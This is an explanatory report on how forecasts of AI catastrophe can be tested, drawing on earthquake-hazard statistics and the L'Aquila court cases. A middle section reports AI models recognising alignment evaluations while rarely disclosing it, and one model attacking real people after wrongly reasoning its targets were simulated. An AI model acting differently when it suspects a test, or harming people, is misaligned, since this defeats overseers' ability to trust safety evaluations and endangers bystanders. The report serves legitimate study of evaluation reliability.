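Suppose instead that the rate doubles every year. If the first year's rate is r, the four rates are r, 2r, 4r and 8r, which add up to 15r. The limit on r is then 0.2, so the rate could have been 1.6 in the fourth year and could be 3.2 in the fifth. A rate of 3.2 means a 96% chance of catastrophe, so four years without one put almost no limit on the risk in the fifth.

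Years without a catastrophe can also be little evidence against a much milder forecast. In the earlier example, where the rate starts at 0.004 a year and doubles every year, the chance of four years without a catastrophe is 94%, and the chance of a catastrophe in the next four years is 62%.

Years with weak AI systems are poor evidence for the same reason. Worried forecasters and sceptics agree that a chatbot from 2022 could not have taken over the world, so those years favour neither side. A better record would include only the time since AI systems gained whatever abilities the forecaster considers dangerous. But a worried forecaster could then say after every quiet year that the dangerous abilities had still not arrived, so the record can count against them only if they name those abilities in advance.

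### Comparing two forecasters

A record too short to establish the rate can still favour one forecaster over another. To find out by how much, we divide the probability one forecaster gave to what happened by the probability the other gave it.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% a decade and another puts it at 1%. A decade without a catastrophe favours the second by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who had thought them equally likely to be right would then give the second a 52% chance of being right. The ratios for successive decades multiply, so reaching 20 to 1 would take about 31 decades without a catastrophe. A catastrophe in the first decade would favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1.

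The last row of the table uses the median forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

| Higher forecast | Lower forecast | Period | One quiet period favours the lower by | Quiet years needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 3 years | 9.9 to 1 | About 4 |
| 50% | 1% | 3 years | 2.0 to 1 | About 13 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 years | 1.1 to 1 | About 310 |
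| 3% | 0.38% | 78 years | 1.03 to 1 | About 8,800 |

High forecasts for the near future are therefore much easier to test than low or distant ones. Christiano's 50% forecast over three years has this advantage, whether or not he is right. Even so, three years without a catastrophe would be only mild evidence against it. Someone who began by thinking a 50% forecast and a 1% forecast equally likely to be right would still give the 50% forecast a one in three chance.

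Most of that evidence might also arrive late. If the 50% comes from a rate that doubles each year, the first year carries only about a 9% chance, and a quiet first year favours the sceptic by 1.1 to 1. The ratio rises to 1.3 to 1 after two quiet years and reaches 2 to 1 only after the third. The quiet years also test Christiano's figure only if development continues at full speed.

### Forecasters who differ only below 1%

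*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses a thought experiment to argue against the idea that two forecasters' records on other questions can separate them when the catastrophe itself can't. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G also knows it but never reports a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different sets of events. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

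The number of forecasts needed depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it takes about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates very unlikely events, the error is "simply empirically undetectable".

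The numbers are large because G is wrong about only 1% of events, and by less than one percentage point each time. G's average extra penalty is about 0.000025 under the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 under the Brier score, while luck moves the score on a single event by several tenths. The essay's figures are only orders of magnitude, and a fuller calculation gives higher ones, about two billion and two trillion.

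But the result depends heavily on F and G forecasting different events. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them, so the luck on those questions cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of these have a true probability below 1%, so about 1,000 questions would be enough for a tournament that asked only about such unlikely events.

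G's error is also mild. To introduce the problem, the essay compares a forecaster who says 1% with one who says one in a million. That gap is far larger than most of those between F and G. Suppose both forecasters answer 300 independent questions where the true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of the events will happen, and by the rule of three, that record favours the lower forecast by about 20 to 1. Overestimates of this kind are detectable if there are enough questions.

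Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is harder to answer. Someone who correctly judges the chances of 300 unlikely bank failures or volcanic eruptions may have no special skill at judging AI takeover, and nobody can write 300 independent questions about AI takeover itself.

It takes many questions to tell which of two forecasters is better, even when the questions are ordinary ones. In the Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a staff member at the forecasting website Metaculus simulated a perfect forecaster and several who made random errors, all answering the same questions. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test detected the difference less than half the time. With 50 questions, the least accurate forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much error did so about 24% of the time.

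Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates of rare events upwards. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster should choose a figure near the top of their range. In a footnote, they more accurately describe the incentive as reporting the mean of the range. The mean can be well above the median, but that doesn't make it an overestimate.

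### The anthropic shadow

Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who looks at the past will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate the danger.

In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a giant volcanic eruption had a chance P of happening in some past period, and humanity had a chance Q of surviving it. Given that people exist today, the chance that the eruption happened is

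PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the result is 9%. Nobody survives most of the histories that include an eruption, so people who estimate the danger from their own past will put it 5.5 times too low. As Q approaches zero, the error grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They think the bias affects estimates based on traces left on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash, more than estimates for exploding stars, which astronomers can also observe in other galaxies.

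Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out a large piece of evidence, because long survival itself suggests that the danger is low. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each million years is either 50% or one in 11, with a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. People look back over 11 million years and find one eruption. Among histories with survivors, that record is about four times as likely under the higher rate, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving for 11 million years is about 280 times as likely under the lower rate. Together, these favour the lower rate, which matches the observed frequency, by about 72 to 1.

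Thomas argues that the survivors' position makes no difference, using the example of an observer on Mars who would have lived to see the Earth destroyed. The Martian can use the Earth's long survival as evidence in the ordinary way. A person on Earth knows the same facts about eruptions, so Thomas thinks the two should reach the same conclusion.

What a record without a catastrophe shows depends largely on whether we should take our own existence for granted. A researcher who seeks out people aged 100 can't credit their diet for their long lives, because anyone who died younger was excluded. If the researcher had chosen the same people when they were young, their survival would be good evidence about the diet. Ćirković and colleagues in effect treat humanity like people chosen at 100. Thomas's arguments against doing so are strong, but he acknowledges that they rely on a disputed view of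 how people should reason about their own existence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that simple estimates from the historical record are probably sound, though its author is open to having missed something.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the selection effect could weaken their limits. They assumed that humans had to reach some stage, such as language or science, before they could study their past. If humans reached it by a single chance event, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, because with a high extinction rate, the few species that reached this stage would mostly have done so early and would see a short history behind them. The limits fail only if the stage almost always takes a very long time to reach, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible. Thomas argues that survival would count as evidence even then.

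For AI extinction, it makes very little difference whether Ćirković and colleagues or Thomas is right. A decade without extinction gives no evidence between a 10% and a 1% risk for that decade if Ćirković and colleagues are right, and favors the 1% estimate by only 1.1 to 1 if Thomas is.

The problem almost disappears for catastrophes that people would survive. With P at 50% and Q at 99%, the model's error is only 0.5%. An AI accident just above the threshold in California's SB 53 would leave billions of people alive to notice it, so the absence of such accidents is ordinary evidence. Even an AI takeover would leave witnesses if it didn't kill everyone.

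### 800 sites and one world

Seismologists also have short records. In *Can Strong-Motion Observations be Used to Constrain Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Estimates?*, Beauval, Bard and colleagues (2008) calculated how long an instrument would have to run at one site to check a hazard estimate there. If strong shaking occurs at random, N occurrences give the rate with a relative error of about 1/√N, so estimating it to within 20% takes 25 occurrences. For a level of shaking that is exceeded once every 475 years on average, that means about 12,000 years of recording. The time needed is the same in quiet and active regions because it depends only on how often shaking exceeds the chosen level.

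Beauval and colleagues found that one of the busiest stations in France could test hazard estimates only up to about 0.001 g, far below the levels of shaking that matter to engineers. El Centro in California has had an instrument since 1934, and even its record can test estimates only up to about 0.1 g.

Seismologists get around this by pooling records from many sites. If each site has 15 years of records, about 800 sites provide the 12,000 years. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* (Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito, 2023) pooled records from 143 Italian stations, most of which had operated for 40 to 45 years, to compare three hazard maps that experts were arguing over. The maps could differ by more than 35% in places like L'Aquila, but the observations could hardly distinguish them. Together, the stations had about 6,000 years of records, in which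 shaking should pass the 475-year level of a correct map only about 13 times.

Pooled sites are not fully independent either, since one earthquake can shake many stations. In Italy, shaking passed at least one of the mapped levels at 64 stations, and 39 earthquakes accounted for all of them. Iervolino and colleagues therefore had to model how shaking at different sites is correlated. Their results apply to the whole country and can't show that a map is right for any particular town. Vanneste and colleagues expect tests over larger areas to be more informative, because more earthquakes contribute to the result.

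Forecasters of a worldwide AI takeover have only one world to observe. Collecting more forecasts doesn't help, because they all concern the same outcome. Hadshar counts 169 forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but what happens by 2100 will provide only one result to test all their forecasts against.

For smaller harms, testers could pool records from different companies or countries, as seismologists pool records from different sites. But many companies use the same few AI models, and a flaw in one model could cause failures at hundreds of them in the same week. If a thousand companies all ran one model safely for a year, that would provide much less than a thousand years of independent evidence.

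## Which parts of an AI catastrophe forecast can be tested now?

Forecasters of AI takeover can observe only one outcome because there is only one world, but their forecasts depend on smaller claims that prove true or false within a few years. For example, someone who expects criminals to cause a catastrophe with AI must also expect AI systems to reach a certain level of skill by a certain date.

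| Part of the forecast | Example of a claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability dates | AI will win a gold medal in a mathematics contest by 2025 | Wait and check |
| Incident counts | There will be 12 serious incidents next year | Count them |
| Safeguard failure rates | A safeguard stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get round it | Make many attempts |
| Help to attackers | AI doubles a novice's chance of completing a task | Run a randomised trial |

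A forecaster could be right about all four and still be wrong about the catastrophe, because the pathway may need a further step that nobody can test.

### Capability dates

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. AI progressed faster than either superforecasters or specialists had expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

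| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results alone favours the specialists by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Together they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but faster progress in AI generally would raise all four, so the real strength of the evidence is somewhere in between.

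Overall, the specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on questions in the specialists' own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the specialists more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

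Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

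The organisers wanted to learn whether the forecasters who were more accurate in the short term were more or less worried about the long term. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of each long-term risk were all close to zero, so the tournament supports neither the sceptics nor the worried forecasters. But it could easily have missed a real relationship. In the Metaculus simulation, even 100 questions were usually too few to reveal a fairly large difference in skill, and many of the tournament's 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

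Forecasts made later have had mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right or fairly close on four benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Some forecasters had apparently not extended the existing trend. Cybench had the largest error, which matters because Murray and colleagues use Cybench scores as an input to their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters also underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue in 2025 and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI.

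The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One question was when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median answers were 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. In 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If that is right, all three groups' median forecasts were probably too late again.

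Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. ForecastBench compares current AI systems with answers that superforecasters gave in 2024, an exercise that Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls fundamentally flawed. *Not So Fast* also points out that professional forecasters have beaten AI systems in all of Metaculus's quarterly contests. Since people disagree about a milestone that had a name and a scoreboard, they are likely to disagree more about a less clearly defined one such as "AGI".

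The panel has also forecast an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, a smaller AI disaster, and losses from cybercrime, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Events may settle the last two forecasts much sooner than the first. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says it intends to identify the most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other topics. That would repeat the tournament's comparison with many more questions about AI.

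### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested one part of a scenario that worries many forecasters, in which AI helps untrained people make a biological weapon. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions turned off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked without guidance on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

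Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. That difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

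Subject specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. If the 12% forecast were right, the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people would be about 9%, so the result is consistent with that forecast. If the 27% forecast were right, the chance of four or fewer among 77 would be less than one in a million, so the forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI.

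They may not have been wrong about how much AI helps. Their figures imply that AI multiplies the chance of success by 2.25, which is within the range from the pooled analysis. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, because so few people finished the core tasks. A result of "no significant difference" from such a trial doesn't show that AI made no difference.

A risk modeller could use the 1.4 as the multiplier for one step in the pathway. The trial doesn't measure the rest of the pathway, such as how many people would try, or whether they could obtain the equipment and materials that Hong and colleagues provided. It also doesn't measure how much AI helps a trained biologist, who would be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

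The result is even weaker evidence about newer models. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week, so they mostly used older models. The results appeared half a year later, in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

Anthropic has since run a different kind of test on Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Teams used the model to write research reports, and graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This suggests that AI's help with research and planning is growing, but the graders' estimate did not come from a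 comparison with a group that worked without AI. The teams produced reports rather than laboratory results, and the novices in the 2025 trial had found YouTube more helpful for their hands-on work than any single AI model. Only another laboratory trial could show whether the multiplier is now well above 1.4.

### Validating a risk model in pieces

A company that models flood losses can check its model against records of floods. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where specialists considered validation one of the least developed parts of AI risk modelling, because catastrophic AI risks have no such record. Modellers can validate a model only by comparing it with outcomes, but they build it to help people avoid those outcomes.

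Backtesting means running a model on past years and comparing its results with what happened. This is difficult even for cybercrime, because a model could match one source's damage figures and fail badly against another's. The specialists expected that once most attackers use AI, trials with volunteers might be the only way to measure its contribution.

They suggested comparing the results of such trials with the matching part of a risk model before adding them to the model. A model that relied on the 27% forecast for novices with AI would have failed this check, even though nobody could test its estimate for the whole pathway.

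Modellers can also look for weaknesses without new data. If they vary one input widely and the forecast barely changes, an error in that input matters little. They can also check whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. These checks measure only how stable a model is, so a model can pass them and still be wrong.

The workshop's most practical suggestion was to keep a list of every assumption in the model, with the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are in it. They would then review the assumptions that might be affected each time a much more capable AI system was released. An estimate from the 2025 trial would have been due for review several times by now.

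### An AI version of the California experiment

Incident counts are the easiest part of an AI catastrophe forecast to test the way the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability tested daily earthquake forecasts in California. Testers would first need to define an incident precisely. They could define it as any event in which an AI system's unauthorised action, or an attacker's use of AI, causes more than $1 million in losses that would not have happened otherwise. They would count connected events as one incident and assign it to the year it began.

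Forecasters would give an expected number of incidents for each range of losses, with one open-ended range for everything above $1 billion. Serafini and colleagues describe California earthquake forecasts that grouped magnitudes the same way, with every earthquake above 8.95 in the last range. Testers should also wait perhaps a year before making the final count, since OpenAI took months to discover some of its 2026 incidents.

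Unlike the research groups in California, AI forecasters who rely on judgment have no code to hand over, but they could submit their numbers before each quarter begins. The testers would score every version, including those a forecaster later regretted. Each forecast would also state how many hours AI agents are likely to work, so that testers could distinguish errors about how safe the agents are from errors about how much they are used.

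Somebody independent has to keep the data. Specialists at the workshop pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports that companies hesitated to give directly to regulators. They also wanted legal protection for developers who disclose risks in good faith, and they thought no organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit it. The earthquake researchers have since released software that packages the data, rules and models from an experiment so that outsiders can repeat the experiment. Whoever keeps the AI data could publish the counts but would probably have to keep some incident details secret, so outsiders could repeat only part of the work.

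The experiment also needs a reference model to compare the forecasts with. Extending the recent trend is a good choice because it takes little work and the tournament's forecasters failed to beat it. Before the first forecast, everyone would have to agree on how to test the predicted number, sizes and types of incidents. An incident's type takes the place of an earthquake's location in these tests.

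### Testing a forecast of 12 incidents

Suppose a forecaster expects 12 incidents in a year. If incidents are independent, the number follows a Poisson distribution:

P(N = k) = e^(−12) 12ᵏ / k!

Adding up these probabilities gives about a 2% chance of five or fewer incidents and a 2% chance of 20 or more, so the 95% range is 6 to 19. The chance of 30 or more is roughly one in 100,000, so 30 incidents would refute the forecast.

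Incidents may come in clusters, as earthquakes do, so testers could use the negative binomial distribution instead, with a variance larger than the mean.

| Variance | 95% range for a forecast of 12 | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the mean (Poisson) | 6 to 19 | About 0.001% |
| Three times the mean | 3 to 26 | 1% |
| Five times the mean | 1 to 31 | 3% |

With thirty incidents, the forecast would still fail the test if the variance were three times the mean, but would pass if it were five times the mean. A forecaster who could choose the variance after seeing the count could make almost any forecast pass. AI testers have only a few years of patchy records from which to estimate the variance, so they would have to agree on a value in advance and accept that it might be wrong.

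The verdict also depends on how many hours agents work. If the forecast of 12 assumed 100 million agent-hours and agents worked 250 million, the forecast rate implies exactly 30 incidents. The forecaster would have correctly predicted how often agents cause harm but underestimated how much people would use them.

Passing the test would be weak evidence for the forecast. If the true average were 18 a year, the forecast of 12 would still pass in nearly two years out of three, even without clustering. Several years of results would be stronger evidence, provided the rate per agent-hour did not change much over that period.

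### From small incidents to catastrophe

Suppose two forecasters both expect 12 incidents a year with losses above $1 million. One thinks incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in losses, which gives 0.012 a year above $1 billion. The other expects ten times that many above $1 billion, or 0.12 a year. Both forecasts could pass a yearly test of the total count every time. Ten years without an incident above $1 billion would favour the lower forecast by only about 3 to 1.

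The California magnitude tests had the same weakness, since nearly all the earthquakes were small. AI forecasts have a further problem because AI systems change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that dangerous abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", meaning as models grow. A forecaster could predict the incidents of 2027 and 2028 very well and still learn little about a system that can do something no earlier system could.

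Failing a test should lower our trust in some forecasts more than in others. If a forecaster derives the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from a model that badly misjudges ordinary cyberattacks, we should trust that estimate less. The same failure would hardly count against a forecast of AI takeover based on quite different reasoning.

### AI systems that recognise tests

Seismologists can monitor a fault without changing its behavior, but an AI system may behave better when it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

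Suppose testers give a system 300 chances to bypass a safeguard and it never tries. By the rule of three, the chance that it would try on any one occasion is probably below 1%. But if it behaved well in 96% of the cases because it suspected a test, the testers could learn only from the other 12, and the chance could be as high as 22%.

That reading of the 96% is pessimistic, because a system that considers whether it is being tested may still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings for signs that such awareness had affected a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found these signs in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. If testers could learn nothing from those cases, the limit in the example would be about 1.7%. cheema's main complaint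 is that Anthropic hardly estimated how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, which testers need to know to choose between the limits of 1% and 22%.

Testers can't rely on a system to reveal when it suspects a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. More realistic tests may help. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues built scenarios that the models they tested could not reliably distinguish from real use (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*), but more capable models may notice differences that those models missed.

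Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

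Incident counts from ordinary use should suffer less from this problem, because most of the work is real and a system that treated all of it as a test would behave well everywhere. But these counts depend on people noticing what the systems do. UK AISI's December study concluded that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so a falling count could mean that systems are safer or that more incidents go undetected.

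## What did courts decide about earthquake risk that was played down or not acted on?

Officials and companies usually have to respond to a forecast long before anyone can test it. After two earthquakes, courts had to decide whether officials or company managers had responded so badly that they deserved punishment or owed damages. In L'Aquila, Italy, an official told worried residents that there was no danger, and six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. At Fukushima, Japan, managers of a nuclear plant had a calculation showing that a tsunami could flood it, and they were waiting for further study when a tsunami flooded the plant.

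### L'Aquila in March 2009

Small earthquakes began around L'Aquila in late 2008 and became more frequent. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, counts about 50 in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Giampaolo Giuliani, a local man who measured radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground, announced that a strong earthquake was near. Seismologists considered his method unsound, but his warnings frightened many people. On 30 March a shock of magnitude 4.1 struck, one of the strongest so far. The regional civil protection office said the same day that it expected no more shocks, although nobody could have known whether more would come.

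Guido Bertolaso, who headed the national Civil Protection Department, sent a group of experts to L'Aquila the next day. He later testified that he had wanted to calm people down and carry out a "media operation". Six scientists and engineers attended the meeting, along with Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis. *The L'Aquila sentences* (EPS News, 2015) lists their three main conclusions: nobody can predict earthquakes with certainty, the hazard around L'Aquila is among the highest in Italy, and the short-term risk of a large earthquake was no higher than before. The public did not see these conclusions until after 6 April.

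Residents instead heard from De Bernardinis. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that he recorded a television interview a few hours before the meeting, and that it aired afterwards. In it, he said scientists had told him there was "no danger" because the tremors were steadily discharging energy, and he recommended a glass of wine. The energy theory is wrong because an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1, so a few hundred small tremors can't use up the energy of a large one.

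Many families in L'Aquila had a custom of going outside after a strong tremor, in case a worse one followed. Two strong tremors hit on the night of 5 April, at 22:48 and 00:39, and some people who would normally have gone outside stayed in. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32. The criminal case concerned 29 people who, according to the prosecution, had stayed indoors because they had been reassured and died when their homes collapsed.

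### The 2012 convictions

In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. He also banned them from public office and ordered them to pay about $10.2 million in damages and costs.

The prosecution accused the seven of assessing the risk poorly and giving the public "inaccurate, incomplete and contradictory" information. Billi accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake's date, place or magnitude. Many people nevertheless believed that Italy had convicted scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. The headline of Columbia Law School's *Italian Scientists' Convictions for Not Predicting Earthquake Reversed* repeats this mistake, although the article itself is more accurate.

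He ruled that a 1992 civil protection law obliged the seven to assess the risk and help prevent harm, and that their analysis had been superficial. He treated them as a single group, making each responsible for what the others had said and known. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, he thought their guilt was greater because they had taken part "uncritically" in Bertolaso's media operation.

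Hazard analysts estimate the chance of earthquake damage without predicting any particular earthquake, so Italian legal scholars made a weak objection when they asked how anyone could foresee the damage without foreseeing the earthquake. A better objection is that Billi appointed no independent experts and so never established what different assessment the seven could have made in March 2009, which is why one critic called the case a trial of science without the science. Scientists had some grounds to fear Billi's reasoning, even though the popular story was wrong about the charge.

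Billi also had to decide whether the reassurance caused the deaths. The defence argued that the victims were free to make their own decisions. An anthropologist called by the prosecution responded with the theory of "social representations", which holds that people's behaviour depends heavily on what authorities tell them, especially when science seems to support it. Billi accepted this as a scientific law, though he added that common sense would have led him to the same result. But the anthropologist had applied the theory using the testimony of the victims' relatives and friends, the same evidence it was supposed to explain. Galluccio (2014), in *Terremoto dell'Aquila e responsabilità penale*, called this a glaring distortion of how courts should establish causes.

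### The appeal and the Supreme Court

In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and engineers. They upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the 29 deaths, cleared him of the other 16 and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended.

The appeal judges considered the duty to assess the risk separately from the duty to inform the public. They found that the 1992 law assigned tasks to civil protection bodies but didn't specify how scientists should assess risk. They also considered each man's words individually and found no evidence that a better assessment had been possible. Informing the public was Civil Protection's job, and the scientists believed they were advising the department. One of them gave interviews after the meeting, but he said only that nobody can predict earthquakes, and no witness mentioned those interviews as a reason for staying indoors.

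De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, made claims about seismology before hearing from the experts. He did not correct those claims at the press conference after the meeting, where he added that he expected no stronger shock for the moment. The judges said he should have listened to the experts and then reported what they thought.

On causation, the appeal judges rejected the anthropologist's theory because nobody had tested it or established how often it was wrong. They started instead from the common observation that people tend to trust official statements backed by science. For each victim, they then looked for proof that the person had always gone outside after tremors, had heard De Bernardinis and had changed this habit because of him. They found that the interview was a cause of some deaths but could not establish that it was a cause of others.

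The Supreme Court upheld the whole appeal judgment on 20 November 2015. Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV), where two of the defendants had worked, reported that the court had rejected every appeal against the six acquittals. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) noted that De Bernardinis's conviction also stood.

*Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello* (Cavallo, 2016) quotes two passages from the Supreme Court's reasons. In one, the court requires civil protection bodies to give the public information that is transparent, scientifically correct and impossible to misunderstand. In the other, it says that scientific inquiry must be completely free and that a scientist's social responsibility begins when the work becomes public. Experts can therefore discuss a danger in private without risking prosecution for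 every mistaken remark.

The rulings are less clear about what scientists should do when an official misstates their findings. Billi had blamed the six partly for not counteracting De Bernardinis's message. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the acquittals were right. But she told Physics World that a technically correct statement is not a good one if people don't use it correctly, and that seismologists must take responsibility for how others hear it.

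Crispi also criticises the remaining conviction. He argues the courts showed that De Bernardinis could have foreseen people feeling reassured, but not that he could have foreseen their deaths. The appeal judges said nobody could rule out a strong earthquake, and Crispi replies that an event nobody can rule out is not necessarily foreseeable. But De Bernardinis could know that L'Aquila had one of the highest earthquake hazards in Italy without knowing when an earthquake would happen. Whether that knowledge is enough for manslaughter is a question of law, and Crispi reports that most Italian scholars have been critical.

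Cavallo, who supports the acquittals, thinks more generally that a court shouldn't convict if the causal link is only probable, because it can't be certain. Few convictions of any kind would meet that standard. The Supreme Court instead asked for a general rule about how people behave, confirmed by the facts about each person strongly enough to leave no reasonable doubt.

### The families' claims

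About forty relatives and other civil parties used the criminal trial to seek damages from the prime minister's office, which is responsible for Civil Protection, according to Blitz Quotidiano. The courts ultimately held the office liable for failing to supervise De Bernardinis, but not for the conduct of the six others. Some relatives also wanted Bertolaso convicted, but a court acquitted him in 2016 after a separate trial.

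Other families sued in the civil courts, with mixed results. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families* describes a case in which the judge accepted that De Bernardinis's words could have influenced residents. The judge then considered whether they had influenced the particular victims whose families had not joined the criminal trial, and ordered the government to pay compensation.

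In another civil ruling in October 2022, a court partly blamed some victims for staying in their building (ANSA, *Shock after L'Aquila quake civil ruling 'blames victims'*, 2022). That year a court also rejected a claim against the prime minister's office over the deaths of seven students. The L'Aquila Court of Appeal upheld this decision in July 2024, attributing the deaths to the students' own "incautious conduct", and ordered the relatives to pay legal costs (ANSA, *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths*, 2024).

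The students' case doesn't strictly contradict the criminal judgment, since the judges there also required proof for each victim. Il Sussidiario's *SENTENZA CHOC TERREMOTO L'AQUILA* defends the 2024 decision on this ground and suggests that weak buildings may have been the main cause. But a court can reject a family's claim as unproven without blaming the victim. It is harsh to call people incautious for staying indoors when a senior official had just said on television that there was no danger.

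### What the Jordan commission recommended

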